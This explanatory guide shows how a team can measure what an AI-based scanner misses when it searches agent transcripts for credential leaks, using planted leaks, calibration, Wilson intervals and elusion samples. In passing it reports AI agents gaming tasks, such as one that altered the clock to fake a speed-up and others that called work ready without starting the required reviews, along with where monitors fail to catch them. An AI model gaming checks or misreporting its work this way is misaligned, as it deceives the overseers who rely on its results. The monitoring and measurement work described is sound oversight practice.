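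Results vary widely between tests. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) found no invented answers in 5,760 responses to questions about absent facts. But in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026), a system that searches contracts for particular clauses returned at least one candidate for 45% of the 2,938 questions that had no annotated answer.

For the credentials team, an invented leak is the less costly error, because a reviewer can open the passage and dismiss the flag.

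### Noticing what is missing

To answer that the evidence cannot settle a question, a model has to notice what the evidence lacks. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found that models are much worse at this than at noticing what is there. The researchers deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and GitHub code changes. They then gave each model the original and the shortened version and asked it to list the missing lines, a task that a short program could do perfectly.

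The researchers scored the answers by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls when a model misses a deleted line or lists a line that is still there. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2, scoring 95.4 on number sequences and 87.3 on poems but only 30.9 on code. The prompts averaged 5,000 tokens, so length was not the main obstacle. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code.

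Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the positions in its input as it writes. The model can attend to the position of an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves no position to attend to. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap. The three models' scores rose by 42% on average, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on code rose from 35.7 to 64.9. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker that shows where to look would help any reader.

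There is little evidence on newer models. In June 2026, the leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still listed only the original 14 models. Fu and colleagues also warn that a model could solve the whole benchmark and still overlook subtler gaps, such as a missing piece of evidence.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied a gap of this subtler kind in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. Some doctors use AI to draft notes from recorded consultations, and a second model, the judge, compares each note with the transcript. The researchers tested eight versions of a judge on pairs of notes, each pair containing a flawed note and its correct version. When the flawed note contained added or altered content, the judges scored it below the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs. When it omitted a fact, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, where chance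 would give 50%. Rewording the prompt or asking eight times did not make the judges usable on single notes.

Changing the task helped more. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one appeared in the note, so each check had a specific target. This caught 25% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. Doing everything in one prompt caught 37%, with 6.2% false alarms. Both versions still missed most omissions. An open request to fill gaps can introduce many errors. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter model that reviewed lists restored 37.5% of the missing items, but it also added about five wrong items to each list that was already complete.

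The credentials team can use both of these remedies. The software can use the coverage manifest to insert a line such as "messages 901 to 2,450 not shown" wherever the scanner's input leaves out part of a transcript. The prompt can list the facts that decide the question (what the agent sent, where it went, who controlled that address, and whether the secret still worked) instead of asking whether anything is missing. The scanner marks each fact as present or absent. If the agent sent something outside and a deciding fact is absent, ordinary code records the transcript as "cannot settle".

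### Correct answers that the evidence does not support

A model can also be right without having the evidence. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a text sufficient if it supports a plausible, definitive answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Leading models at the time still answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases where the text was insufficient. A lucky guess or a fact remembered from training earns a point in a quiz, but in an investigation it could mislead people about what the evidence established.

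Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, developed a scoring method that separates the two. They picked 64 cases from saved runs of AI agents working in a simulated bank. Each case had one action and one value used in it, such as an account number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna then had to reconstruct where the value came from, including which earlier records contained it and which of those records the agent had cited.

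The agents cited records by short labels, which mean nothing without a table linking each label to a record. In one case, an agent read a bill, sent money to the account number on it, and gave "in-3" as its basis. Sonnet answered that the agent had cited the bill, whether or not the evidence included the table. The full record shows that this answer is correct, but without the table, the evidence doesn't show that "in-3" means the bill.

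Yun and colleagues give every answer four scores:

| Answer | Matches the full record (W) | Is what the visible evidence justifies (G) | Is justified and definite (D) | Asserts something unsupported (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The bill", without the table | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Cannot tell", without the table | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "The bill", with the table | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

G alone would reward a model that always abstained when evidence was thin, so D shows how many questions it actually settled.

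In 28 of the 64 cases, nobody could answer the citation question without the table. Sonnet abstained in only two of these cases and made unsupported assertions in the other 26, of which 22 matched the full record. Luna abstained in seven and made unsupported assertions in 21, of which 12 matched. An evaluator who compared answers only with the full record would have counted those matches as successes.

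With the table, Sonnet gave justified answers in 49 of the 64 cases, up from 26. Its agreement with the full record rose only from 46 cases to 49, so the table mostly helped Sonnet support answers it had previously guessed correctly.

Asking a second model would not have exposed the guesses, because both models gave the same unsupported but correct answer in 11 cases. A simple program that matched values and looked up labels was right in all 64 cases, with and without the table, and abstained when it had to. Even with the table, the models made 12 to 16 errors, so a team that has preserved the right evidence can't assume a model will read it correctly. The study is small, with one simulated bank and one answer per model in each condition, and it does not show how often real logs lack such tables.

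It also shows how to distinguish between different negative answers. Without the table, the justified answer was "none" in 18 cases, "the agent recorded no citations" in another 18, and "cannot tell" in the remaining 28. A program that stored all three as an empty list would lose the distinction.

This problem is worse for leaks, because "no leak" is the correct answer for almost every transcript. Suppose the scanner calls transcript 118266 clean after reading 900 of its 2,450 messages. If the unread messages contain no leak, the answer scores 1 on W but 0 on G, because the scanner hadn't read enough to justify it.

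### Taking the evidence away

Removing some of the evidence can show whether a model's answers depend on it. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with and without the correct option. With the correct option available, the models' abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63%. Removing it raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. How often a model abstains may therefore depend more on its general tendency to abstain than on the evidence.

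Bi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, tried a more realistic version. Models investigated aircraft accidents, vehicle defects and other incidents by requesting items from a case file. They either closed the case by naming a cause or left it open and named what was missing. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the right cause in 84% of cases, but it closed 17 of the 41 cases that official investigators had left undetermined.

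The researchers then removed the items that a conclusion depended on and, as a control, removed the same number of other items. Gemini closed cases only 7 percentage points less often when the necessary items were missing than when the other items were. The difference was 26 points for a much smaller model that Bi and colleagues had trained on 545 example investigations.

That small model was too reluctant to close cases, however, and closed only 45% of those it should have. Further training that rewarded only the decision whether to close a case raised this to 81%, and the model still left 85% of the undetermined cases open. After this training, its decisions depended somewhat less on the evidence. When the researchers instead used another model's ratings of the quality of its conclusions as the reward, the small model stopped closing cases altogether.

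Good scores can also come from a shortcut. Most of the aviation cases ended undetermined, while most of the cases from four transport and chemical-safety boards ended with a cause. A rule that used only a case's source had a balanced accuracy of 83.0%, close to the best trained model's 83.3%. Within each source, the rule scored 50% and the model 74.1%. A scanner could likewise score well on the company's log by treating every scheduled job as harmless, so the team should also calculate scores separately for each type of session.

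The team can run the removal test on transcripts in which a test agent sends a dummy key. If the team deletes every message that reveals what the uploaded file contained, the scanner's answer should change from "found" to "cannot settle". If it instead deletes the same number of irrelevant messages, the answer should stay "found".

### What "95% sure" should mean

A null result is more useful with a probability, provided the probability is calibrated. Among answers that give a 95% probability that nothing is there, about 95% should be right. If staff carefully reread 200 transcripts with that answer, they should find the behaviour in about ten. If they find it in 40, the scanner should have reported 80%.

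Raw accuracy is a poor substitute. Suppose that 1% of transcripts contain the behaviour, the pipeline's sensitivity is 80%, and its specificity, the share of clean transcripts that it leaves unflagged, is 95%. The table compares it with a system that answers "not found" every time, using 10,000 transcripts:

| | Pipeline | Always "not found" |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of the 100 transcripts with the behaviour | 80 | 0 |
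| Unflagged, of the 9,900 clean transcripts | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| "Not found" answers that are right | 9,405 of 9,425, or 99.8% | 9,900 of 10,000, or 99% |
| All answers that are right | 94.9% | 99% |
| Balanced accuracy | 87.5% | 50% |

The useless system has the higher overall accuracy. The two systems' figures for "not found" also look similar, although the pipeline misses 20 cases and the useless system misses 100. The useless system would even be perfectly calibrated if it marked every answer "99% sure". Calibration therefore means little unless the team also knows the sensitivity.

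A calibrated figure can also be wrong when the team applies it to different transcripts. If the behaviour occurred in 10% of transcripts, the same pipeline's "not found" would be right 97.7% of the time. If it occurred in 50%, that would fall to 82.6%. If the experimental agents that engineers start by hand leak more often than ordinary sessions do, a figure based on ordinary sessions would be too high for them.

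Confidence about single transcripts also doesn't carry over to the whole log. If each "not found" answer has a 99.8% chance of being correct, a batch of 1,000 contains about two missed cases on average, so the team can't conclude that no leak occurred that month.

High accuracy figures also take a lot of work to check. To find ten errors among answers that are right 99.8% of the time, staff would have to reread about 4,700 transcripts, which would take almost 800 hours at ten minutes each. Measuring misses takes less work with planted positives, which are transcripts known to contain the behaviour.

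### Where the confidence figure comes from

| Method | What the figure measures | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence: ask the model how sure it is | What the model writes when asked | Nothing, until the team checks it against known cases |
| Repeated sampling: ask many times and count the answers | How consistent the model is | Nothing about whether the consistent answer is right |
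| Separate verifier: have another model or a program check the answer | Whether the check succeeds | For an exact check by a program, a correct result for the records supplied; for a model, no more than its measured error rate |
| Conformal method: set a threshold using known cases | The share of leaks that fall below the threshold | An upper limit on that share, if new leaks resemble the known ones |

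Asking a model to state its confidence takes almost no extra work. Kirichenko and colleagues cite several studies in which stated confidence performed poorly or did not carry over to new tasks, and others in which a suitable prompt or further training improved it.

Repeated sampling shows when a model's answers vary, but not when they are consistently wrong. The judges that Fox and colleagues tested gave the same verdict on the same note 93% of the time, yet they were close to chance on omissions. A refinement called semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) points out that such measures estimate whether an answer is wrong, and that a different signal is needed to tell whether the question can be answered. For example, if a model sees only half a transcript, ten identical "not found" answers provide no evidence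 about the other half.

A separate verifier can supply that second signal. Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether a text was sufficient to answer a question, without showing it the true answer, and the model was right on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They also combined a sufficiency rating from a smaller model with the answering model's confidence to decide when to abstain. The share of correct answers among those given rose by between 2% and 10%.

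Conformal methods are the only ones of the four with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the scanner gives every transcript a suspicion score, and the team has n transcripts with known leaks. The team chooses the share of leaks that it is willing to miss, α, and calculates:

k = α × (n + 1), rounded down

It then takes the kth lowest score among the known leaks as the threshold. Transcripts that score below the threshold get "not found", and people read the rest. With 99 known leaks and α at 5%, k is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. If a new leak is the same sort of case as the known ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 5%. With fewer than 19 known leaks, k is 0 and the method can't guarantee the 5% limit.

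The guarantee covers leaks overall, so the scanner could miss more than 5% of a particular type. If the team wrote its 99 examples itself and made them too obvious, the real miss rate could be far above 5%. The method limits the share of leaks that the scanner misses, but the chance that a particular "not found" is right also depends on how common leaks are. If the scanner gives a few of the known leaks low scores, the threshold will be so low that people have to read most of the log.

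For the credentials search, the team has ordinary code assign the type of answer before considering any confidence figure. The 600 partly read transcripts and the 4,000 sessions without a transcript get "cannot settle", whatever confidence the scanner reports. The 9,400 transcripts the scanner read to the end get "not found", with a figure based on the scanner's measured sensitivity. The 186,000 that the filter set aside also get "not found", but with a separate and probably lower figure, because no model or person read them. Only sessions whose complete records rule out any outgoing transmission get "not there".

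## Measuring how much the search misses

The credentials team has "not found" answers for about 195,000 transcripts, but it doesn't know how often the pipeline reports a leak when there is one. The earlier calculations assumed a sensitivity of 90%. To measure it, the team needs planted positives, and because real leaks are scarce, it has to make most of these itself. It then runs them through the pipeline with everything else and counts how many appear in the final answer.

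### Checking the scanner

The scanner is the easiest part to test, and Dubois and colleagues describe how in a guide that pools the experience of the UK AI Security Institute, METR and other groups. CAISI, part of NIST, contributed lessons from its own searches for agents that cheat, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

In the guide's example, agents did worse than expected on hacking challenges because some refused to do the work. The keyword search missed clear refusals, so the researchers wrote a prompt asking a language model to sort transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. They tried this scanner on 10 transcripts, then on 10 more. It sometimes continued the agent's task instead of grading the transcript, so they clarified the prompt. They then compared its labels with a researcher's on 400 samples, and 99% matched.

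Even so, a scanner can agree almost perfectly with a definition that is too narrow. The review found that some models gave up and claimed that the challenge was unsolvable or the test environment was broken, a kind of refusal that the definitions did not cover. The researchers added it to the definition of indirect refusal and ran the scanner again.

Dubois and colleagues advise labelling some transcripts that the scanner did not flag, because otherwise its misses cannot be found. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built scanners for four kinds of flaw in tests of AI agents. Reviewers read a much larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the unflagged ones. They confirmed 20 cases in which a task had not made clear what form the answer should take, and the scanner running on GPT-5.4 had flagged 14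 of them, or 70%. But each miss in the sample represented many unflagged transcripts that nobody had read. When the researchers weighted the cases to account for this, the scanner's estimated sensitivity fell to 25%.

### Planting leaks before the first stage

A test of the whole pipeline has to start where the pipeline starts, with the stored log:

1. Collect the cases. Use real past incidents first, then sessions in which a test agent sends a dummy key. Make the rest by adding a leak to copies of ordinary transcripts from the same month.
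2. Vary their form, severity and position. The agent might paste a key into a command, upload a file that contains one, or send a session cookie. Some leaks should come early in a short session and others deep in a very long one.
3. Make the surrounding records match. The key-management system must list the dummy keys as working, and the receiving address must not appear on the company's list of its own domains. Otherwise a reviewer would be right to dismiss the leak.
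4. Check that each transcript contains the behaviour, and note the messages in which it occurs.
5. Add the cases to a copy of the log before the first-stage filter runs, with the same tags and metadata as real sessions. Only one person should know which they are.
6. Run the pipeline unchanged, with its usual filter, limits, prompts, summaries and reviewers.
7. Count the planted leaks that the final answer reports. A case counts only if the answer identifies the right session for the right reason.

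Step 4 is necessary because an attempt to create a positive example can fail. Mohl and colleagues gave some agents the solution to a task in advance and told them not to reveal it. The agents often did the task honestly, sometimes failing it, so the transcripts rarely showed clear use of the solution. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes transcripts of misbehaviour and lists the messages that contain the evidence. A model then does a further check. The list also helps with step 7, because it shows whether a scanner flagged the planted leak or something harmless in the same transcript.

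Planting many leaks at once can make the last step, reporting, look more reliable than it is. A monthly report will mention leaks if the scanner flagged dozens of them, but it might omit a single flag among hundreds of routine findings. The team therefore runs the reporting step once for each planted leak that the scanner flags, with no other planted leaks in the input.

### The scanner's 94% and the pipeline's 72%

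The company plants 100 leaks, and the final answer reports 72 of them. The team's notes show where the other 28 disappeared:

| Stage | Leaks remaining | What happened to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Planted in the log | 100 | |
| Passed the filter | 83 | The filter set 17 transcripts aside |
| Reached by the scanner | 80 | 3 leaks came after the scanner's limit of 400,000 tokens |
| Flagged by the scanner | 75 | The scanner read 5 leaks and did not flag them |
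| Reported in the final answer | 72 | The scanner labelled 3 leaks "configuration problem", and the reporting step left them out |

If the team had tested only the scanner, by giving it the right passages, they would have measured a sensitivity of 94% (75 out of 80). Suppose the chance of a leak was 10% before the search and the log is complete. After a null result, the remaining chance of a leak would be 0.7% with a sensitivity of 94%, but 3.0% with a sensitivity of 72%.

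In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) found a more extreme loss at the last stage. They studied an agent that takes orders in English and Mandarin for a coffee brand in Singapore. Test software generated conversations with five to nine customer turns. A language model judge scored each conversation and could add a note about a suspected bug. A separate automatic gate decided whether the conversation passed. For comparison, human reviewers read the full conversations and the agent's tool calls.

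In one batch, reviewers found nine patterns (defects that recurred across conversations), and the automated system caught two of them, or 22% (95% interval 6.3% to 54.7%). In a batch of 100 conversations that included the first batch, human review confirmed 23 defects. The gate did not fail any of the conversations, so it caught none of the 23 (95% interval 0% to 14.3%). "One in five" is a rough figure for the whole project because the batches counted different things.

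The judge wrote bug notes on 125 of 220 conversations, but none of these notes led to a failure at the gate. The judge could score only three qualities: whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its replies. It therefore filed 113 of the 114 notes about order confirmation or the contents of the cart under "brand voice". The gate did not use these scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule.

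Anyone testing the judge alone would have credited it with many of those notes. Zhang and colleagues did not check each note against a human finding, so we don't know how many were correct. The study also covers only one product, and its test conversations over-represent the situations the gate handles worst, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. But any pipeline could have a broken connection between judge and gate, and only a test that runs through to the final answer will find it.

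### Defects that need the whole conversation

The automated system in *Catching One in Five* did best on defects that a reader can see in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language. It did much worse when the evidence was spread over several turns.

In one test, a customer asks what is in the cart, then mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. To judge the agent's reply, a reader has to compare the allergy with the items in the cart. In another test, a customer asks for the price of a flat white, asks two questions about caffeine, and then says "just confirm my order". The order is three turns back, so the last reply may look polite and correct even if the agent has lost track of the order or changed the price.

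Omissions are hard to spot for a similar reason. When Transluce searched real coding sessions, its judges could sometimes tell that an agent had called its work ready to merge without starting the required reviews. Confirming this meant checking the entire transcript to make sure the agent had never started them.

The credentials team should therefore vary the distance between the message where an agent reads a key and the message where the key leaves the company. The two should be next to each other in some planted cases, and hundreds of messages apart or in two different agents' transcripts in others. If every planted leak fits in one command, the test can't show how well the pipeline finds leaks that are more spread out.

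### How precise the 72% is

Another 100 planted leaks would probably not give exactly 72 again. The Wilson interval, which Zhang and colleagues also used, shows how much of this is chance. It contains every true sensitivity p that is reasonably compatible with the observed share p̂ among n cases. At the 95% level, "compatible" means that the two differ by at most 1.96 standard errors:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

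With p̂ = 0.72 and n = 100, this holds for every p from 62.5% to 79.9%. The simpler formula in many textbooks puts p̂ under the square root in place of p, and it fails when p̂ is at or near 0 or 1. For 0 catches out of 23, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 14.3%.

A smaller test would give a much less precise estimate. If the team had planted 25 leaks and found 18, which is also 72%, the interval would run from 52.4% to 85.7%. If it had found 288 of 400, the interval would run from 67.4% to 76.2%. Mohl and colleagues recommend aiming for about 100 confirmed positives, although they struggled to reach that number.

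The calculation treats the cases as independent. If the team writes ten leaks and makes ten near-copies of each, the search will tend to find or miss all the copies of a leak together, and the result will be little more precise than a test with ten cases. The interval also doesn't account for any difference between planted leaks and real ones.

### Are planted leaks too easy?

The main objection to the 72% is that people write the leaks they can imagine, and a scanner's prompt usually describes the same ones. Real leaks may not match that description as closely. When Mohl and colleagues told agents to reveal that they had seen the answers, the scanners flagged almost every transcript, but the researchers considered such cases much less realistic. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) likewise warns that its prompted examples are often obvious. Agents kept mentioning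 that the user had told them to sabotage the task, so METR had a model remove those remarks from the reasoning.

The team can make its cases more realistic in a similar way. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) used 500 transcripts from a pipeline in which one model writes a transcript of misbehaviour, another judges whether it looks real, and the transcript is revised until it passes. The process adds ordinary details such as errors and recoveries, but a transcript that looks real to a model may still differ from what is in the company's log.

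Real past incidents don't have to be invented, but there are seldom enough of them for a precise estimate. Anthropic's September search found all four of its known incidents again, which gives a Wilson interval of 51% to 100% for the share of such incidents it finds. Real cases can also be alike. Transluce found severe cases of agents weakening review in 1.9% of the sessions in a public dataset, but almost half of those cases came from one user's sessions. Known incidents also exclude any that nobody noticed. METR found its 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking, in which an agent games a task instead of doing it, mainly through keyword searches, odd scores and automated classification, so the set is missing cases that its methods would not catch.

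Having people re-read ordinary transcripts can reveal real misses, including ones that nobody would have thought to plant as tests. METR's monitors failed to flag a few obvious cases that its staff found by other means. In one, an agent asked to speed up some code instead altered the clock so that its program appeared to run a thousand times faster. The monitor identified only legitimate improvements and gave the run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10.

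Measuring misses is difficult because people have to read so many transcripts. If 10% of transcripts contain a behaviour, they have to read about 1,000 to find 100 cases. If one in 1,000 contains a leak, they have to read about 100,000, or about half of the company's log. This is partly why even OpenAI cannot yet confidently measure its misses on open-ended real traffic, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. A smaller random sample of the transcripts the search set aside, called an elusion sample, can still give an upper limit on how many leaks are likely to remain there.

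Human readers also miss things. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently read 80 conversations without seeing the judge's scores. One reported defects in 15 and the other in nine, with eight in common. They disagreed on eight others, and in seven of those, one reader had overlooked a real defect. If people miss the same subtle cases as the scanner, its measured sensitivity will be too high. Dubois and colleagues advise hiding the scanner's verdicts from the readers so that they do not repeat its mistakes. In the final test by Mohl and colleagues, the reviewers could see the scanner's verdicts.

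Separate figures for each type of behaviour make the 72% less dependent on what the team chose to plant. Mohl and colleagues gave two models the same prompts and found that sensitivity varied widely with the type of flaw. The ranges are 95% intervals:

| Flaw in the test | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could guess the answer | 93% (80–100%) | 44% (29–64%) |
| The agent could find the answer without doing the task | 70% (58–84%) | 42% (33–53%) |
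| The form of the answer was unclear | 25% (13–51%) | 45% (27–70%) |
| The agent's tools did not work | 74% (42–100%) | 17% (0–46%) |

A single average for either model would hide these differences, and neither model was better throughout. The company's 72% conceals a similar spread:

| Planted leak | Reported | Sensitivity | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key appears in the outgoing command | 37 of 40 | 92.5% | 80.1–97.4% |
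| The agent uploads a file whose contents appear earlier | 20 of 30 | 66.7% | 48.8–80.8% |
| The agent sends a session cookie or an encoded key | 13 of 20 | 65.0% | 43.3–81.9% |
| One agent reads the key and another sends it | 2 of 10 | 20.0% | 5.7–51.0% |

The overall figure is 72% partly because the team planted more leaks of the easiest type than of any other. If real leaks were spread equally over the four types, the sensitivity would be about 61%. Nobody knows the real proportions, so the team should report the figure for each type along with the total. The last row shows that a null result is only weak evidence that there were no leaks involving two agents. Ten cases are too few to conclude much more, so the next round of planting should include more of them.

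The team can also use the 28 misses to improve the pipeline, by adding patterns to the filter, splitting the long transcripts and changing the reporting step to include the leaks labelled "configuration problem". But it then needs new cases to measure the result. In the tests by Mohl and colleagues, the Claude scanner for guessable answers had a sensitivity of 98% on the data used to develop it and 44% on new data. Overfitting may explain only part of the drop, because the first figure rested on only ten confirmed cases and the new data came partly from different tests. The team should also repeat the measurement whenever it changes the scanner's model, because another model may respond differently to the same prompt, as Dubois and colleagues point out.

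## What zero findings allow you to conclude in numbers

The credentials team knows from its planted leaks that the pipeline reports about 72% of them. But no model or person has read the 186,000 transcripts that the filter set aside. Staff draw 3,000 of these at random and read each in full, which takes 500 hours at ten minutes per transcript. They find no leaks. This result limits how many leaks the 186,000 transcripts could plausibly contain. It is much weaker evidence about whether any leak happened at all, which needs a different calculation.

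### The rule of three

Suppose that a share p of the set-aside transcripts contain a leak. A transcript drawn at random is then clean with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean sample becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies:

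(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. With 3,000 clean transcripts, the upper limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which is 186 of the 186,000.

The rule comes from medical statistics. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) traces it to papers from 1981 and 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications, and states it for samples of more than 30. With 10 clean cases, the rule gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

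Readers also miss things. If they catch only a share s of the leaks in front of them, a random transcript produces a finding with probability ps, and the limit becomes:

p ≈ 3/(ns)

If the staff catch 90% of leaks, the limit rises to 0.11%, or about 207 transcripts.

The limit of 186 means that if 186 transcripts contained a leak, a sample of this size would turn up none of them only about 5% of the time. Neither 186 nor 207 is an estimate of how many leaks there are. Nor does the limit mean that there is a 95% probability of fewer than 186, because that also depends on how common leaks seemed beforehand. Winkler and colleagues give the example of a new contrast agent, a substance that makes organs easier to see on a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for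 the new agent's risk, twelve times the old agent's risk. But suppose doctors expected the two agents to be about equally risky, and were 95% sure that the new one was less than five times as risky. After the same 167 patients, they could be 95% sure that its risk was below 0.11%.

A cautious limit can mislead in the other direction if someone uses it in a further calculation. The newborn daughter of one of the three authors was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% if calculated with the rule-of-three limit as the test's false-alarm rate, but 5.3% with the authors' best estimate of that rate. Similarly, if the credentials team treated 0.1% as the normal rate of leaks, it would overestimate how many of the scanner's future flags were real leaks.

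### When the limit holds

O'Reilly's *Case Summary* gives the textbook conditions for the rule as independent events and a constant probability. Drawing transcripts at random from the whole pile comes close enough to meeting both. Each transcript that staff read leaves one fewer to draw from, and *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (Stevenson and Bin-Hezam, 2023) describes work that uses the hypergeometric distribution to allow for this. Here the correction lowers the limit only from 186 to 184.

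The error can be far larger if the sample isn't random. If staff read the 3,000 shortest transcripts to save time, the result applies only to short transcripts, and they would have no chance of finding a leak deep in a long session. A random number generator should pick the transcripts, and staff should not replace the ones that are tedious or hard to open.

The team also has to measure the share s. It can plant 50 leaks among the 3,000 transcripts without telling the readers which they are. If the readers find 45, the estimate of s is 90%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 79% to 96%. At the bottom of that interval, the limit would be about 237 transcripts.

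### Elusion samples in lawsuits

Elusion samples like this one come from large lawsuits, in which each side has to hand over the documents relevant to the case. Software usually helps decide which documents people read. Roitblat (2007), in *Search and Information Retrieval Science*, proposed checking the documents that the search rejected, and used "elusion" for the share of them that it should have found.

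Lawyers had good reason to check the documents their searches rejected. Roitblat recounts a 1985 study by Blair and Maron in which lawyers searched about 40,000 documents for a lawsuit over a train accident. The lawyers believed they had found more than 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found only about 20%. One side's documents mentioned an "accident" or a "disaster", while the other side's referred to "the unfortunate incident", and the lawyers had not thought of all the words people might use. Reading a sample of the rejected documents can reveal this kind of failure, because the readers don't depend on the search terms.

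Roitblat borrowed the test from factory inspection. The team chooses the highest elusion rate it will tolerate and a level of confidence, reads a random sample, and passes the search only if the sample contains nothing relevant. The sample size comes from the equation behind the rule of three, solved for n:

n = log(α) / log(1 − p)

Here α is the accepted chance of passing a search whose elusion rate is exactly at the limit. With α at 0.02, a limit of 2% requires a sample of 194 documents, and a limit of 0.1% requires 3,911. The credentials team accepted an α of 0.05, which lowers the requirement for the 0.1% limit to 2,995 transcripts. The required sample barely grows with the size of the collection, so the test is practical even for very large ones.

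### How an elusion sample can flatter a search

A very poor search can still have a low elusion rate. Suppose the company's pipeline had found 20 leaks and the set-aside pile held another 186. Elusion would be only 0.1%, yet the pipeline would have found fewer than one leak in ten.

The sample also covers only one of the places where a search can miss relevant material. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, discusses a 2026 experiment by the law firm Redgrave, in which 24 reviewers went through 45,004 documents about opioid marketing, using software that learned from their decisions. The elusion sample contained nothing relevant, so the software reported that the review had found 100% of the relevant documents. When an expert read a random sample of the whole collection, the figure was 64%. Reviewers had opened many of the missing documents and wrongly marked them irrelevant, so these were not in the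 set that the elusion sample came from. The 64% is also uncertain, because the expert later changed his mind about ten documents he had marked irrelevant, after seeing an AI system's reasons for including them.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* shows how large the effect could be in an invented case with five million documents:

| Pile | Documents | Relevant, according to a sample |
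|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked relevant | 250,000 | 225,000 |
| Reviewers marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 300,000 |
| Nobody read | 4,000,000 | 80,000 |

Someone who samples only the unread pile would take all 250,000 as correct, add the 80,000 to get a total of 330,000 relevant documents, and conclude that the review had found 76% of them. Samples from all three piles show that the review found 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%. The article cites five real comparisons in which the elusion method overstated the result by 16 to 36 percentage points. Its author advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks on what the other side hands over, but the arithmetic is the same for either side.

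Courts have differed on elusion tests. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* reports that in 2018 a court found an elusion test reasonable and proportionate for checking an agreed list of keywords. More recently, judges in lawsuits over insulin prices and over assaults by Uber drivers rejected plans that relied on an elusion sample alone, and required samples from all three piles. In another case (ruling on FindLaw), the court ordered an elusion test but included documents that reviewers had marked irrelevant in the pile to be sampled.

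The company's search has the same gap. Of the 28 planted leaks that its pipeline missed, the filter set aside 17 and later stages missed the other 11, so the team should also sample the 10,000 transcripts that passed the filter. If staff read 1,000 of these and find no leaks, the upper limit for the 10,000 is 0.3%, or 30 transcripts with leaks.

The limit for the two piles together is still about 186, not the 216 that comes from adding their separate limits. It corresponds to the case where every leak is in the pile that staff sampled more thinly. If both piles were at their limits, the chance of finding no leaks in either sample would be 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three limits makes the result more pessimistic than the 5% level implies. For the same reason, if the company repeated the exercise for a year with the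 same numbers and never found a leak, the limit for the whole year would be about 186 transcripts, not twelve times as many.

People who read an elusion sample may also apply a different standard from the original reviewers. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project* (Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) studied experienced barristers working on a lawsuit in Ireland with more than 300 million documents. It found elusion tests "highly unreliable" for calculating how much a review had found. One reason it gives is that the readers usually have an incentive to mark as few documents relevant as possible, since every relevant document lowers the score. The barristers also disagreed a good deal in ordinary review. When pairs of them read the same documents, they agreed on 56% to 97% of them, depending on the subject. In one group of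 four, a reviewer was still marking 97% of a batch relevant when two colleagues had fallen to 15% and 3%.

In the credentials case, the people who built the filter would have a similar incentive to explain away a doubtful upload, so staff from outside that team should do the reading. Mixing in planted leaks also helps, because readers who expect to find something are less likely to skim.

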